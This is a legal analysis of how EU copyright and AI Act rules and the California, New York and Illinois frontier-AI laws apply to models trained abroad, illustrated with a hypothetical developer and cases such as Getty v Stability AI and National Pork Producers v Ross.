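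Alder's lawyers could still argue that a policy for a training run in Singapore need not cover opt-outs, because Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with Union copyright law, and that law does not prohibit copying in Singapore. Only the recital clearly contradicts this, and under the Court of Justice's case law a recital has no binding force of its own. But the Commission probably has the better case. The article also requires developers, in particular, to identify and comply with opt-outs under the 2019 directive, and it makes no exception for copies made abroad. The newspaper's opt-out is valid under EU law whichever country the developer's software visits from.

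### Getty Images v Stability AI

Without a rule like recital 106, a copyright owner may have very little to rely on when the training happened abroad. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI, alleging that it had copied Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text.

By trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty abandoned its claims about training and about the model's outputs, and its database right claim ended with them. Stability had its seat in London and supplied the model to people in the UK, but neither fact was enough without an act of copying there.

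The remaining claim in the copyright case was about importing. UK law makes it an infringement to import or distribute an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Parliament wrote this rule with foreign manufacture in mind. Under section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so a court treats DVDs made abroad as if they had been made in the UK.

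Getty tried to apply this test to the model's weights. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty claimed that bringing the weights into the UK infringed its copyright because it would have been an infringement for Stability to make them there. Getty did not contend that the weights contained its photographs. A law firm's note on Mondaq calls this a "but for" argument, because Getty argued that the model could not have existed without the Getty pictures in the training data.

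Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so weights that arrived over the internet could count as one. But A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains that she found the weights had never stored or copied a copyright work, so they were not an infringing copy. The law firm also warns of a possible conflict with data protection regulators, who are considering a similar question about models and personal data.

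Getty's main difficulty with this last claim was that the finished model did not contain copies of the photographs. The border was a smaller obstacle, because section 27 already allows a British judge to consider what happened in a foreign factory or data centre. If the weights had contained copies, the place of training would have mattered much less, because every download would have brought those copies into the UK.

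The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point but refused Stability permission to appeal against her separate finding of trade mark infringement, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Her order also records that Getty withdrew its primary copyright claim at the very end of the proceedings and that she did not rule on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" and probably that of "article". The lawyers Popple and Acton (2026) point out that it will not settle whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of the works it was trained on, because Getty never alleged this at trial.

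### Two cases in the EU

In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, made the argument that Getty had left out. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts could retrieve them largely intact. On this reasoning, a copyright owner may not need to know where the developer trained the model. If the developer publishes the weights, each download in Germany brings a copy of the lyrics into the country. If it keeps the weights on servers in Virginia and sells API access, the owner has to rely on the lyrics that appear in answers to German users.

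*Like Company v Google* is the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles to train and run the chatbot Gemini. An Advocate General, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) devotes a section to whether EU copyright can protect owners against training outside the Union. But he regards the case's questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He advises the judges to declare those questions inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He adds that the exception for text and data mining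 generally permits training, which Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes is true unless publishers opt out.

Szpunar treats the chatbot's answers as the part of the case that matters. He considers that the EU's right for press publishers can apply when Gemini retrieves a Hungarian article and rewrites it for a reader, without violating the principle of territoriality. His opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges follow it, they will decide what Google may deliver to users and leave foreign training for a later case.

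### Extraterritoriality and territorial extension

Some critics think that the EU is using the Act to legislate for the rest of the world. How fair this is depends partly on what counts as extraterritorial. Joanne Scott's *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014) distinguishes extraterritorial laws, which impose duties on people who have no relevant territorial connection with the state, from territorial extension, in which a local connection triggers the law but the regulator must then take account of conduct or circumstances abroad. Scott found that the EU rarely passes extraterritorial laws but often uses territorial extension.

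A European ban on training with opted-out works anywhere in the world would be extraterritorial in this sense. Article 53 is instead a territorial extension, because it applies once Alder supplies its model in Paris, and the AI Office then considers what Alder did in Singapore or country B. If Alder supplies nobody in the EU, it may treat opt-outs however local law allows.

Early notification is harder to classify. If the duty binds Alder before its training run begins, Alder has not yet supplied the model, and the only connection with Europe is Alder's plan to sell there. That is a good reason to confine the duty to developers that intend to sell in the EU.

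The Court of Justice approved a similar technique in 2011, in case C-366/10. The EU had extended its emissions trading scheme to aviation, so that from 2012 an airline using an EU airport had to surrender permits for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic or the United States. American airlines argued that the EU was regulating other countries' airspace.

The Court disagreed. The scheme applied only to aircraft that landed at or took off from an EU airport, where they came under the EU's full jurisdiction, and the airlines had chosen to fly there. The EU could require companies to meet its environmental standards as a condition of doing business in its territory, even if some of the pollution began elsewhere.

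Much of this also applies to AI. Alder chooses to sell in Paris, and the EU attaches conditions to those sales, some of which concern events in country B. But while Dutch officials can detain an aircraft at Schiphol, they have nothing comparable to seize when a model is offered through an API.

The aviation case also shows that winning in court can achieve little when other governments refuse to accept the result. China told its airlines not to take part in the scheme without permission. In 2012, the US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents before airlines had to submit their first permits for them.

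### Can Europe regulate only its own copy?

The most serious complaint about overreach is that the Act's conditions are hard to confine to Europe. A kettle manufacturer can fit an automatic switch only to the kettles it ships to France, but Alder cannot easily train a separate model for Europe when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If it removes the Ghent newspaper from the data to comply with the Act, the model it sells in Los Angeles will not have learned from the newspaper either. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this non-divisibility in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) and counts it among the conditions that allow EU rules to spread to other countries.

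Singapore's legislators chose to allow this kind of copying. They could reasonably complain that the EU has reversed their decision for any model that its developer also wants to sell in Europe. Scott's distinction explains why the EU has a basis for its rule, but it does not resolve this complaint. US Vice-President JD Vance made a similar complaint more bluntly in Paris in February 2025, when he said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

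Defenders of the Act can reply that the developer is still free to train a separate model for Europe or stay out of the market. Leaving a market of about 450 million people would be expensive, but flying elsewhere would have been expensive for the airlines too, and the Court did not think that this made the EU's conditions unlawful. The complaint is also much stronger against some duties than others. Alder can record its energy use or publish a list of web domains without changing the model its customers in Los Angeles get.

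### Effects in place of supply

The EU could also try to justify its rules by the effects of foreign training. In the leading case, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using rebates and payments to shut out its competitor AMD. Some of the conduct involved deals with Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer, over processors for delivery in China. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over those deals.

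In Intel v Commission (C-413/14 P, 2017), the Court of Justice held that EU competition law can apply to foreign conduct that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, a rule known as the qualified effects test. Probable effects were enough, and the Court considered Intel's conduct as a whole rather than deal by deal. Intel's overall strategy was to keep Lenovo laptops with AMD processors off every market, including the European one. The Court sent the case back on other grounds.

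Jurisdiction based on market placement does not depend on this test, because supply in the EU is already a territorial connection. The test might help to defend early notification. A pre-training run in country B has no effect on anyone in Europe on its own, but it looks more like the Lenovo deals if it is the first step in a plan to sell the model in Paris. The effect is still hard to call immediate, because months may pass between the run and the sale, and Alder may abandon the model in the meantime. Intel was also a competition case, and it is uncertain whether the Court would apply the same reasoning to a duty to report a training run.

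### Shrimp and turtles

Trade law raises a further objection. A country may want to exclude a product because of how it was made, even though the product itself is no different. The United States did this with shrimp, banning imports from countries that did not make their trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which are grids that let sea turtles escape from the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

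In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, but it left open the possibility that a country may set conditions on production abroad. It observed that such conditions may be a common feature of the measures the trade treaty's exceptions permit. It also found a sufficient connection between the United States and the turtles, which migrate through American waters.

The United States lost because of how it had applied the ban. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with some governments but not others, and given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants about four months. After the ruling, it agreed to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised arrangement in 2001.

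The AI Act compares fairly well with the original shrimp ban. A developer in Paris has the same training duties as one in Singapore. Developers can follow the Commission's Code of Practice, a set of detailed measures for meeting the duties, or show by other adequate means that they comply. This resembles the flexibility that allowed the American rule to be upheld. Most of the duties also concern the product itself, since training determines what a model can do and how it behaves.

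Ignoring an opt-out is like the harm to sea turtles in the WTO's US–Shrimp dispute, which buyers could not detect in the shrimp. If Mrs Justice Smith is right that a model need not contain the works it was trained on, a customer may be unable to tell from the finished model whether its developer respected opt-outs. The EU can at least point to a local interest, because many of the copyright owners who opt out are European.

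A dispute over API access would probably fall under the WTO's agreement on services rather than its agreement on goods, which applied in the shrimp case. A complainant would first have to show that the EU had broken a commitment under the services agreement, which is difficult when European developers face the same duties. If the complainant showed this, the EU could not use the conservation exception that helped the United States, because the services agreement lacks one. The nearest alternative covers measures needed to enforce a country's other laws. The EU would have to argue that it was enforcing its copyright rules, and the complainant would answer that those rules do not apply to copying in Singapore.

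## Which developers do California and New York cover?

In California and New York, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a large enough model, even if it has no customers yet, whereas the EU's AI Act applies to a developer because of what it supplies. New York also requires some link between the model and the state, but the text of California's law does not.

### California's definition

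AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. A frontier model is a foundation model above that threshold. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This last definition is close to the EU's idea of a general-purpose model, but SB 53's threshold is a thousand times the European Commission's indicator of 10^23.

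The words "intends to use" make Alder a frontier developer from the day its ten-week training run starts. The run passes 10^26 operations after roughly 23 days, so without those words Alder could argue that it was not yet a frontier developer during the first three weeks. The word "initiated" probably also covers a company that pays a contractor to do the training.

The phrase "has trained" sets no time limit, so a company that trained one such model in 2025 and has since withdrawn it still fits the definition.

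The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore passed the threshold, even if it did the two stages on different continents. If a start-up in Oakland fine-tunes Alder's published weights with 10^23 operations, the result is probably a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the start-up is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and Alder used nearly all of it.

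These definitions do not refer to California. DLA Piper (2025) noted the same gap when comparing SB 53 with New York's law, and found it unclear whether any developer would be covered by one law but not the other. Read literally, SB 53 requires a company in Seoul that trains its models in Malaysia and sells them only in Japan to publish its safety plans, if the company is large enough. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes.

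The legislature probably did not mean SB 53 to reach that far. California's courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state, and the US Constitution also sets limits. SB 53 therefore has a territorial limit, but a foreign developer has to guess where it lies. One paying customer or a rented computing cluster in California might be enough to bring the developer under the law. An office with two recruiters is less likely to be enough.

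California may change its definitions without settling whether a developer needs a link to the state to be covered. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. The required considerations do not include a developer's link to the state.

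### New York's three links

New York adopted California's definition of a frontier developer almost word for word and added a scope clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

Any one of the three connecting factors is enough, because "or" joins them. "Developed" refers to where the developer made the model. "Deployed" is a form of market placement, because the Act defines deploying as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. "Operating" refers to where the model runs, or perhaps to where people use it. New York can therefore regulate a model that a company trains in Buffalo and sells only in Japan, as well as one that it trains in Thailand and sells in Buffalo.

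The Act does not define "developed". Development clearly includes training, and on an ordinary reading it also includes designing the model, writing the training code and testing the result. Suppose Alder opens a research office in Brooklyn, where twelve engineers design the reinforcement learning for its next model. The chips stay in country B, and Alder sells the finished model only in Asia. New York could still say that Alder developed the model partly in New York, so a rule based on the place of development could cover a model trained entirely abroad.

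Alder's lawyers might reply that "in whole or in part" applies only to "operating", the word next to it. Section 1428, on registration, makes that reading difficult to defend. It requires a large developer to file a statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. The phrase "in whole or in part in New York state" follows that list after a comma, so it most naturally applies to all three verbs. The scope clause probably has the same meaning.

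Another difference from California is that New York's clause limits the law to certain models, not certain developers. If Alder sells one frontier model in New York and another only in Asia, the safety framework it must publish has to cover only the New York model, unless the Asian one has some other link to the state. SB 53 has no such limit, so once it applies to Alder, its wording covers all of Alder's frontier models.

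The clause predates the 2026 amendments, as DLA Piper's December 2025 comparison shows. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could also help the state defend the law against a constitutional challenge.

### A lawyer in Manhattan

Suppose a lawyer in Manhattan asks Alder's model to summarise a contract. Her laptop sends the text to a server in country A, which does all the computation and sends back the summary. Whether the model was operating in New York depends on what counts as operating.

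Alder could argue that a model operates where its weights and chips are, and that only text entered New York, just as only a voice does when someone there telephones a foreign expert. The state would reply that the model operated "in part" in New York, because the lawyer typed her request and read the answer in Manhattan, and a model does nothing until someone prompts it.

A court could usually avoid the question, because Alder has also deployed the model by making it available to the lawyer. The definition of "deploy" doesn't specify a place either, so Alder might argue that it made the model available in country A. That argument would be unlikely to succeed if Alder had opened an account for a Manhattan law firm and sent the bills there.

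The word "operating" matters more when Alder has not dealt with anyone in New York:

- A company in Singapore builds a customer-service assistant on Alder's model and sells it to a hotel in Brooklyn. Alder made the model available only in Singapore, so the link depends on whether the hotel's use counts as operation in New York.
- Alder publishes its weights under a licence that forbids use in New York, but a programmer in Queens runs a copy anyway. The chips are in Queens, so the model is operating there on either reading.
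- Alder rents servers near Buffalo to answer requests from Canada. The model operates in New York if the location of the chips counts, even though nobody in the state uses it.
- A customer in Toronto has the model, running abroad, take control of an office computer in Albany to sort files and send emails. It is harder to say here that nothing operates in New York except text.

The programmer in Queens is the most troublesome case for a developer. In the EU, Alder could rely on the Commission's view that responsibility shifts to whoever brings the model in if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. RAISE has no such rule, so as worded it can apply to Alder's model because a stranger ignored the licence.

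A judge might be reluctant to impose duties on Alder that were triggered by something it had tried to prevent. The registration section somewhat supports this reluctance, since it applies when a developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. Davis Polk (2026) similarly describes the whole Act as covering developers who "develop, deploy, or operate in New York". That summary fits the registration section better than the scope clause, where "operating" describes the model, regardless of who runs it. The office that administers RAISE can issue regulations, so it could settle what "operating" means before a court has to.

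### What triggers each duty

A developer can fall under either law for months before it has to publish anything. The duties arise at different times, and many apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Becoming one; no release needed |
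| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Discovering the incident in California; in New York, determining that it happened or having good reason to believe so |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months |
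| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making a statement |
| Protect employees who report dangers (California only) | All frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Employing people who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| File a disclosure statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York |

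The framework duty applies earliest. Alder earns $2 billion a year, so it is a large frontier developer from the first day of its training run. From that day, California requires its framework to describe how it sets risk thresholds and protects unreleased weights, even before anyone in Los Angeles can use the model. New York requires the same once the model has a link to the state. If Alder develops the model entirely in countries A and B, that link may not exist until the model launches in New York.

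A smaller developer has to include much less in its transparency report. It must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

Because "deploy" isn't tied to a place, the two laws can produce different deadlines for the same model. If Alder launches a model in Seoul in March and in California and New York in June, the literal wording of California's law makes the report due in March. New York's Act doesn't yet apply to the model in March, so the report there should be due in June. Alder could argue that by June the model was no longer "new" and needed no report, but a court is unlikely to accept this because it would reward every developer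 that launched somewhere else first.

The incident-reporting rules have no territorial wording either, so the victim need not be in the United States. Critical safety incidents include loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, and certain thefts of model weights that lead to death or injury. If Alder's model injured someone in Jakarta in such an incident, Alder would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York, assuming the model was within each law's scope. This makes sense if the purpose is early warning, because a similar accident could later happen in either state.

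### New York's disclosure statement

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Each developer must also pay its share of the cost of administering the law.

Filing this statement is much closer to registering a company than to obtaining a licence for a medicine. The statement identifies the developer, its principal place of business, any offices in New York, three contacts and the main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the previous five years, which may be unwelcome to a foreign laboratory whose investors value their privacy. The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

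The section does not require anyone to judge whether the model is safe, and it gives the office no express power to refuse a complete statement. It also does not require a foreign developer to open a local office or appoint a local representative, so Alder could list a contact in country A. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened an online registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Neither the law nor the state's announcement named a company that must register. The office will publish a list of companies that register, which should give the first public indication of how many foreign developers think RAISE applies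 to them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general had also set up a team to enforce the law.

### From computing costs to revenue

RAISE originally had a different test for which developers it covered. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which repealed the original article and replaced it.

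The original version of New York's act used spending on computation to determine which developers it covered. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models.

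A model also qualified as a frontier model if a developer distilled it from another frontier model and the computation cost more than $5 million. This rule mainly stopped big developers from leaving their smaller, distilled models outside the law. It mostly would not have caught small laboratories that copied leading models at low cost. A laboratory that distilled one model for $8 million had trained a frontier model, but it was still $92 million short of being a large developer.

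The final version drops both the distillation rule and the cost tests. Hochul wanted the $500 million revenue threshold so that New York would match California, and National Law Review quotes the aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

The change helps a foreign laboratory that has a lot of funding but little revenue. Suppose one in Warsaw has revenue of $60 million and trains a model with 2×10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, as Alder's do, the run takes about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs about $111 million. The original law would have made the laboratory a large developer, required to write a safety and security protocol before releasing the model. Under the final version, it is an ordinary frontier developer. If it sells the model in New York, it must publish the short transparency report,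 report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it doesn't need a framework or a disclosure statement. It also doesn't face the attorney general's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

A company with high revenue can face stricter rules even if its model cost less to train. An online retailer in Seoul with $3 billion in revenue might train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations for about $67 million at the same price. The original law would not have treated this as a frontier model. The final version makes the retailer a large frontier developer, even if its AI business has never earned anything, because the revenue test counts revenue from any business, including sales outside the United States. If the retailer bought the Warsaw laboratory, the laboratory would probably become a large frontier developer too, since the retailer's revenue would count as that of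 an affiliate.

Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford compliance staff but a poor measure of danger, as the Warsaw laboratory's model is the larger of the two. The distillation change has a similar weakness, because a distilled model that takes 10^25 operations now falls below the threshold in both states, whatever it can do and whoever makes it.

### California's other approach

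Another California AI law, AB 2013, does specify its connection to the state. It requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data before a system or service, or a substantial modification of one, "is made publicly available to Californians for use", according to the official digest of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers had to publish their first documentation by 1 January 2026.

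AB 2013 is a fairly pure example of market-placement jurisdiction. It applies regardless of where a model was trained, and it has no threshold for computation or revenue. A four-person company in Tallinn that offers a small image generator worldwide must comply if people in California can sign up. SB 53 does not cover that company because its model is far too small. If Alder trains an enormous model but does not release it to anyone, it fits SB 53's definition of a frontier developer but has nothing to document under AB 2013.

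A lawyer could use AB 2013 to argue that SB 53 reaches beyond California's market, because the legislature evidently knew how to limit a law to products available to Californians and chose not to do so in SB 53. This argument has limited force. The two laws began as separate bills in different years, and SB 53 regulates work done before anyone receives a product, so its drafters had good reason not to copy AB 2013's wording. They could have written a broader link to the state, as New York did.

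### Illinois

Illinois has since passed a law that combines the two approaches. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Like California's law, it has no general scope clause, so its duties to publish reports and disclose incidents do not expressly require a link to Illinois. Like New York's, it requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". This difference is more significant than the one between California's two laws because both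 rules are in the same statute. A court could conclude that the reporting duties extend further than the registration duty, or that the legislature borrowed sections from two states without checking how they fitted together.

Some of the borrowing looks hasty. New York's section on missing disclosures refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines, and Illinois copied the mistake.

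Illinois also changed the definition of a frontier developer slightly. It covers someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough computing power, but leaves out the words about computing power the developer intends to use. Since a frontier model is one that "was trained" above the threshold, Alder has a better argument under Illinois law than under California law that it isn't covered during the first 23 days of its run. The difference is small and ends once the run passes 10^26 operations.

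The main addition is an annual independent audit for large developers, which could matter more to a foreign company than the wording of the definitions. Illinois cannot send inspectors to country A without permission, but it can require Alder to hire a private auditor and give the auditor access to the records there. The law also lets a developer insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

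Law firms disagree about whether the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they do in effect, while Levi and his colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for which developers the laws cover, because the thresholds are the same and a developer that meets them and sells across the country will probably fall under all three laws. The duties are more of a patchwork, since only Illinois requires audits and only New York does not protect whistleblowers.

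### How the laws apply to Alder

Alder passes the computation and revenue tests in all three states. The table assumes that no one in the United States helped to develop the model. "On the wording" means that the definition fits but a court might require some link to the state. The answers are the same whether or not Alder keeps its sales offices.

| Law | Alder sells API access in Los Angeles and New York | Publishes weights, licence excludes only the EU | Keeps the model internal | Sells API access only in Asia |
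|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the wording | Yes, on the wording |
| New York, RAISE | Yes, "deployed" | Yes, "deployed", and "operating" once someone there runs a copy | Only if it operates in New York, for example through use by staff there | Only if it operates in New York, for example on servers there |
| California, AB 2013 | Yes, if the public can sign up | Probably, as Californians can download it | No | No |
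| Illinois, reports and incidents | Yes, on the wording | Yes | Yes, on the wording | Yes, on the wording |
| Illinois, disclosure statement | Only if Alder also supplies customers in Illinois | Probably, as people in Illinois can download it | Only if Alder operates it in Illinois | Only if Alder operates it in Illinois |

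## May a US state regulate models trained outside it?

A US state can usually set conditions on what companies sell there, even when those conditions concern work done elsewhere. It probably cannot regulate a developer that has no connection to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which requires such a connection, is therefore easier to defend than California's SB 53, whose wording covers a company in Seoul that sells its models only in Japan. No court appears to have ruled on either law's territorial reach, so the best guide is how courts have treated state rules about other products, especially pork.

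### The dormant Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. It does not expressly stop states from regulating the same commerce when Congress has not acted, but the Supreme Court has inferred a limit on their power to do so. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies while Congress is not using its own power.

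The limit protects a national market. If Wisconsin taxed milk from Illinois, Illinois might tax Wisconsin cheese in return, and Illinois voters could not vote out the Wisconsin legislators who started it. Congress can permit a state law that judges would otherwise strike down, or override one that they would uphold.

Courts have used three tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Under one, a law that clearly discriminates against businesses from other states is nearly always invalid. California would fail this test if it demanded safety reports only for models trained outside the state, unless it could show that no even-handed rule would serve the same legitimate purpose.

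Courts have sometimes used the extraterritoriality test to strike down laws that control commerce wholly outside the state, even when the laws treat everyone alike. In 1935, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a New York rule against selling milk that a dealer had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price.

Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court upholds an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, an Arizona official had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California. The order was meant to give Arizona credit for the quality of the melons, but the company would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing shed to comply.

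### Pigs in other states

In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork if the pig or its mother was kept in a pen too small to turn around in. California imports most of its pork, so farmers in states such as Iowa would bear most of the cost. Two farming associations sued. The rule closely resembles an AI law based on market placement, because it restricts sales in California based on how the product was made elsewhere.

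In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers asked for an "almost per se" ban on state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state, and all nine Justices refused. Justice Gorsuch explained that many ordinary state laws affect how people behave elsewhere. As he read the older cases, such as the one about Vermont milk, the Court had objected to laws that deliberately deprived other states' businesses and consumers of a competitive advantage.

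Some of the extraterritoriality test survives. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), an industry group's paper, points to a footnote about an earlier case in which Illinois had tried to regulate company takeovers between out-of-state parties. The Court suggested there that such disputes might test "the territorial limits of state authority" under other parts of the Constitution. In 2025 a federal appeals court relied on what remains of the test when it kept a block on a Minnesota law against steep rises in generic drug prices. The law would have controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states.

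The Justices split much more untidily over *Pike*:

| Justices | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against California's moral and health interests? | Result they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the *Pike* claim continue |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |

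The farmers lost because only four Justices thought both that the burden could be substantial and that courts could do the weighing. Five accepted the first point and six accepted the second. Justice Scalia had expressed Gorsuch's doubt about weighing in 1988, when he compared applying *Pike* to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Lawyers disagree about how much of *Pike* is left. The Congressional Research Service thinks challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court weighs a law's burdens on interstate commerce against its local benefits. An article in the Cato Institute's Supreme Court review, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), counts a solid majority of the Justices as still supporting the test. The votes favour Cato's reading, but the majority also urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down a law that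 voters or legislators adopted. A challenger can therefore still use *Pike* but is unlikely to win often.

### New York's law under the three tests

New York's RAISE Act does not discriminate against out-of-state models, since it applies the same rules wherever a model comes from. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* reaches the same conclusion about all the significant state AI laws it considers. Challengers are therefore left with arguments based on extraterritoriality and the *Pike* balancing test.

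New York's best argument is that RAISE requires less of developers than Proposition 12 does of farmers. If Alder sells API access in Manhattan, it has chosen to do business in the state. New York then requires it to publish a safety plan of its own design, follow the plan and report serious incidents. None of these duties prescribes how to train a model. Gorsuch and three other Justices observed that pork producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California, or leave the California market, and Alder can likewise leave New York.

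The best argument against the law is again non-divisibility. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out that a farmer can build new pens for the pigs that go to California, but an AI lab cannot afford 50 training runs to satisfy 50 states. The investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state AI proposals impose burdens on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their local benefits.

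The training-run argument would be strong against a state that told developers which data to use or which answers a model must refuse to give. It is much weaker against RAISE, because Alder can write one safety plan and publish it for all 50 states. If Alder chose to promise in its plan that it would delay a release after a bad test result, the law might still change a model indirectly by making Alder keep that promise.

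The balancing is hard to do with real numbers. Suppose compliance costs Alder $5 million a year, or 0.25% of its $2 billion revenue. The law aims, among other things, to prevent incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Counting property alone, Alder's compliance would break even if it cut the yearly chance of such an incident in New York by half a percentage point (0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million). That is a large reduction to expect from a published plan, and nobody knows the true figure. But New York does not have to prove that compliance breaks even. It loses only if the burden is *clearly* excessive, and the law also aims to prevent deaths, which a judge cannot easily put a dollar value on. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to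 safety commitments.

Alder would have a better case if RAISE applied only because the programmer in Queens had ignored its licence and run a copy of its published weights. Alder could not then avoid the law by leaving the New York market, because it would never have entered it. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. An API provider can usually tell from billing records and internet addresses, but a developer that has published its weights can't do so for copies on other people's computers. A court could accept Alder's objection and still let New York apply RAISE to developers that sell there.

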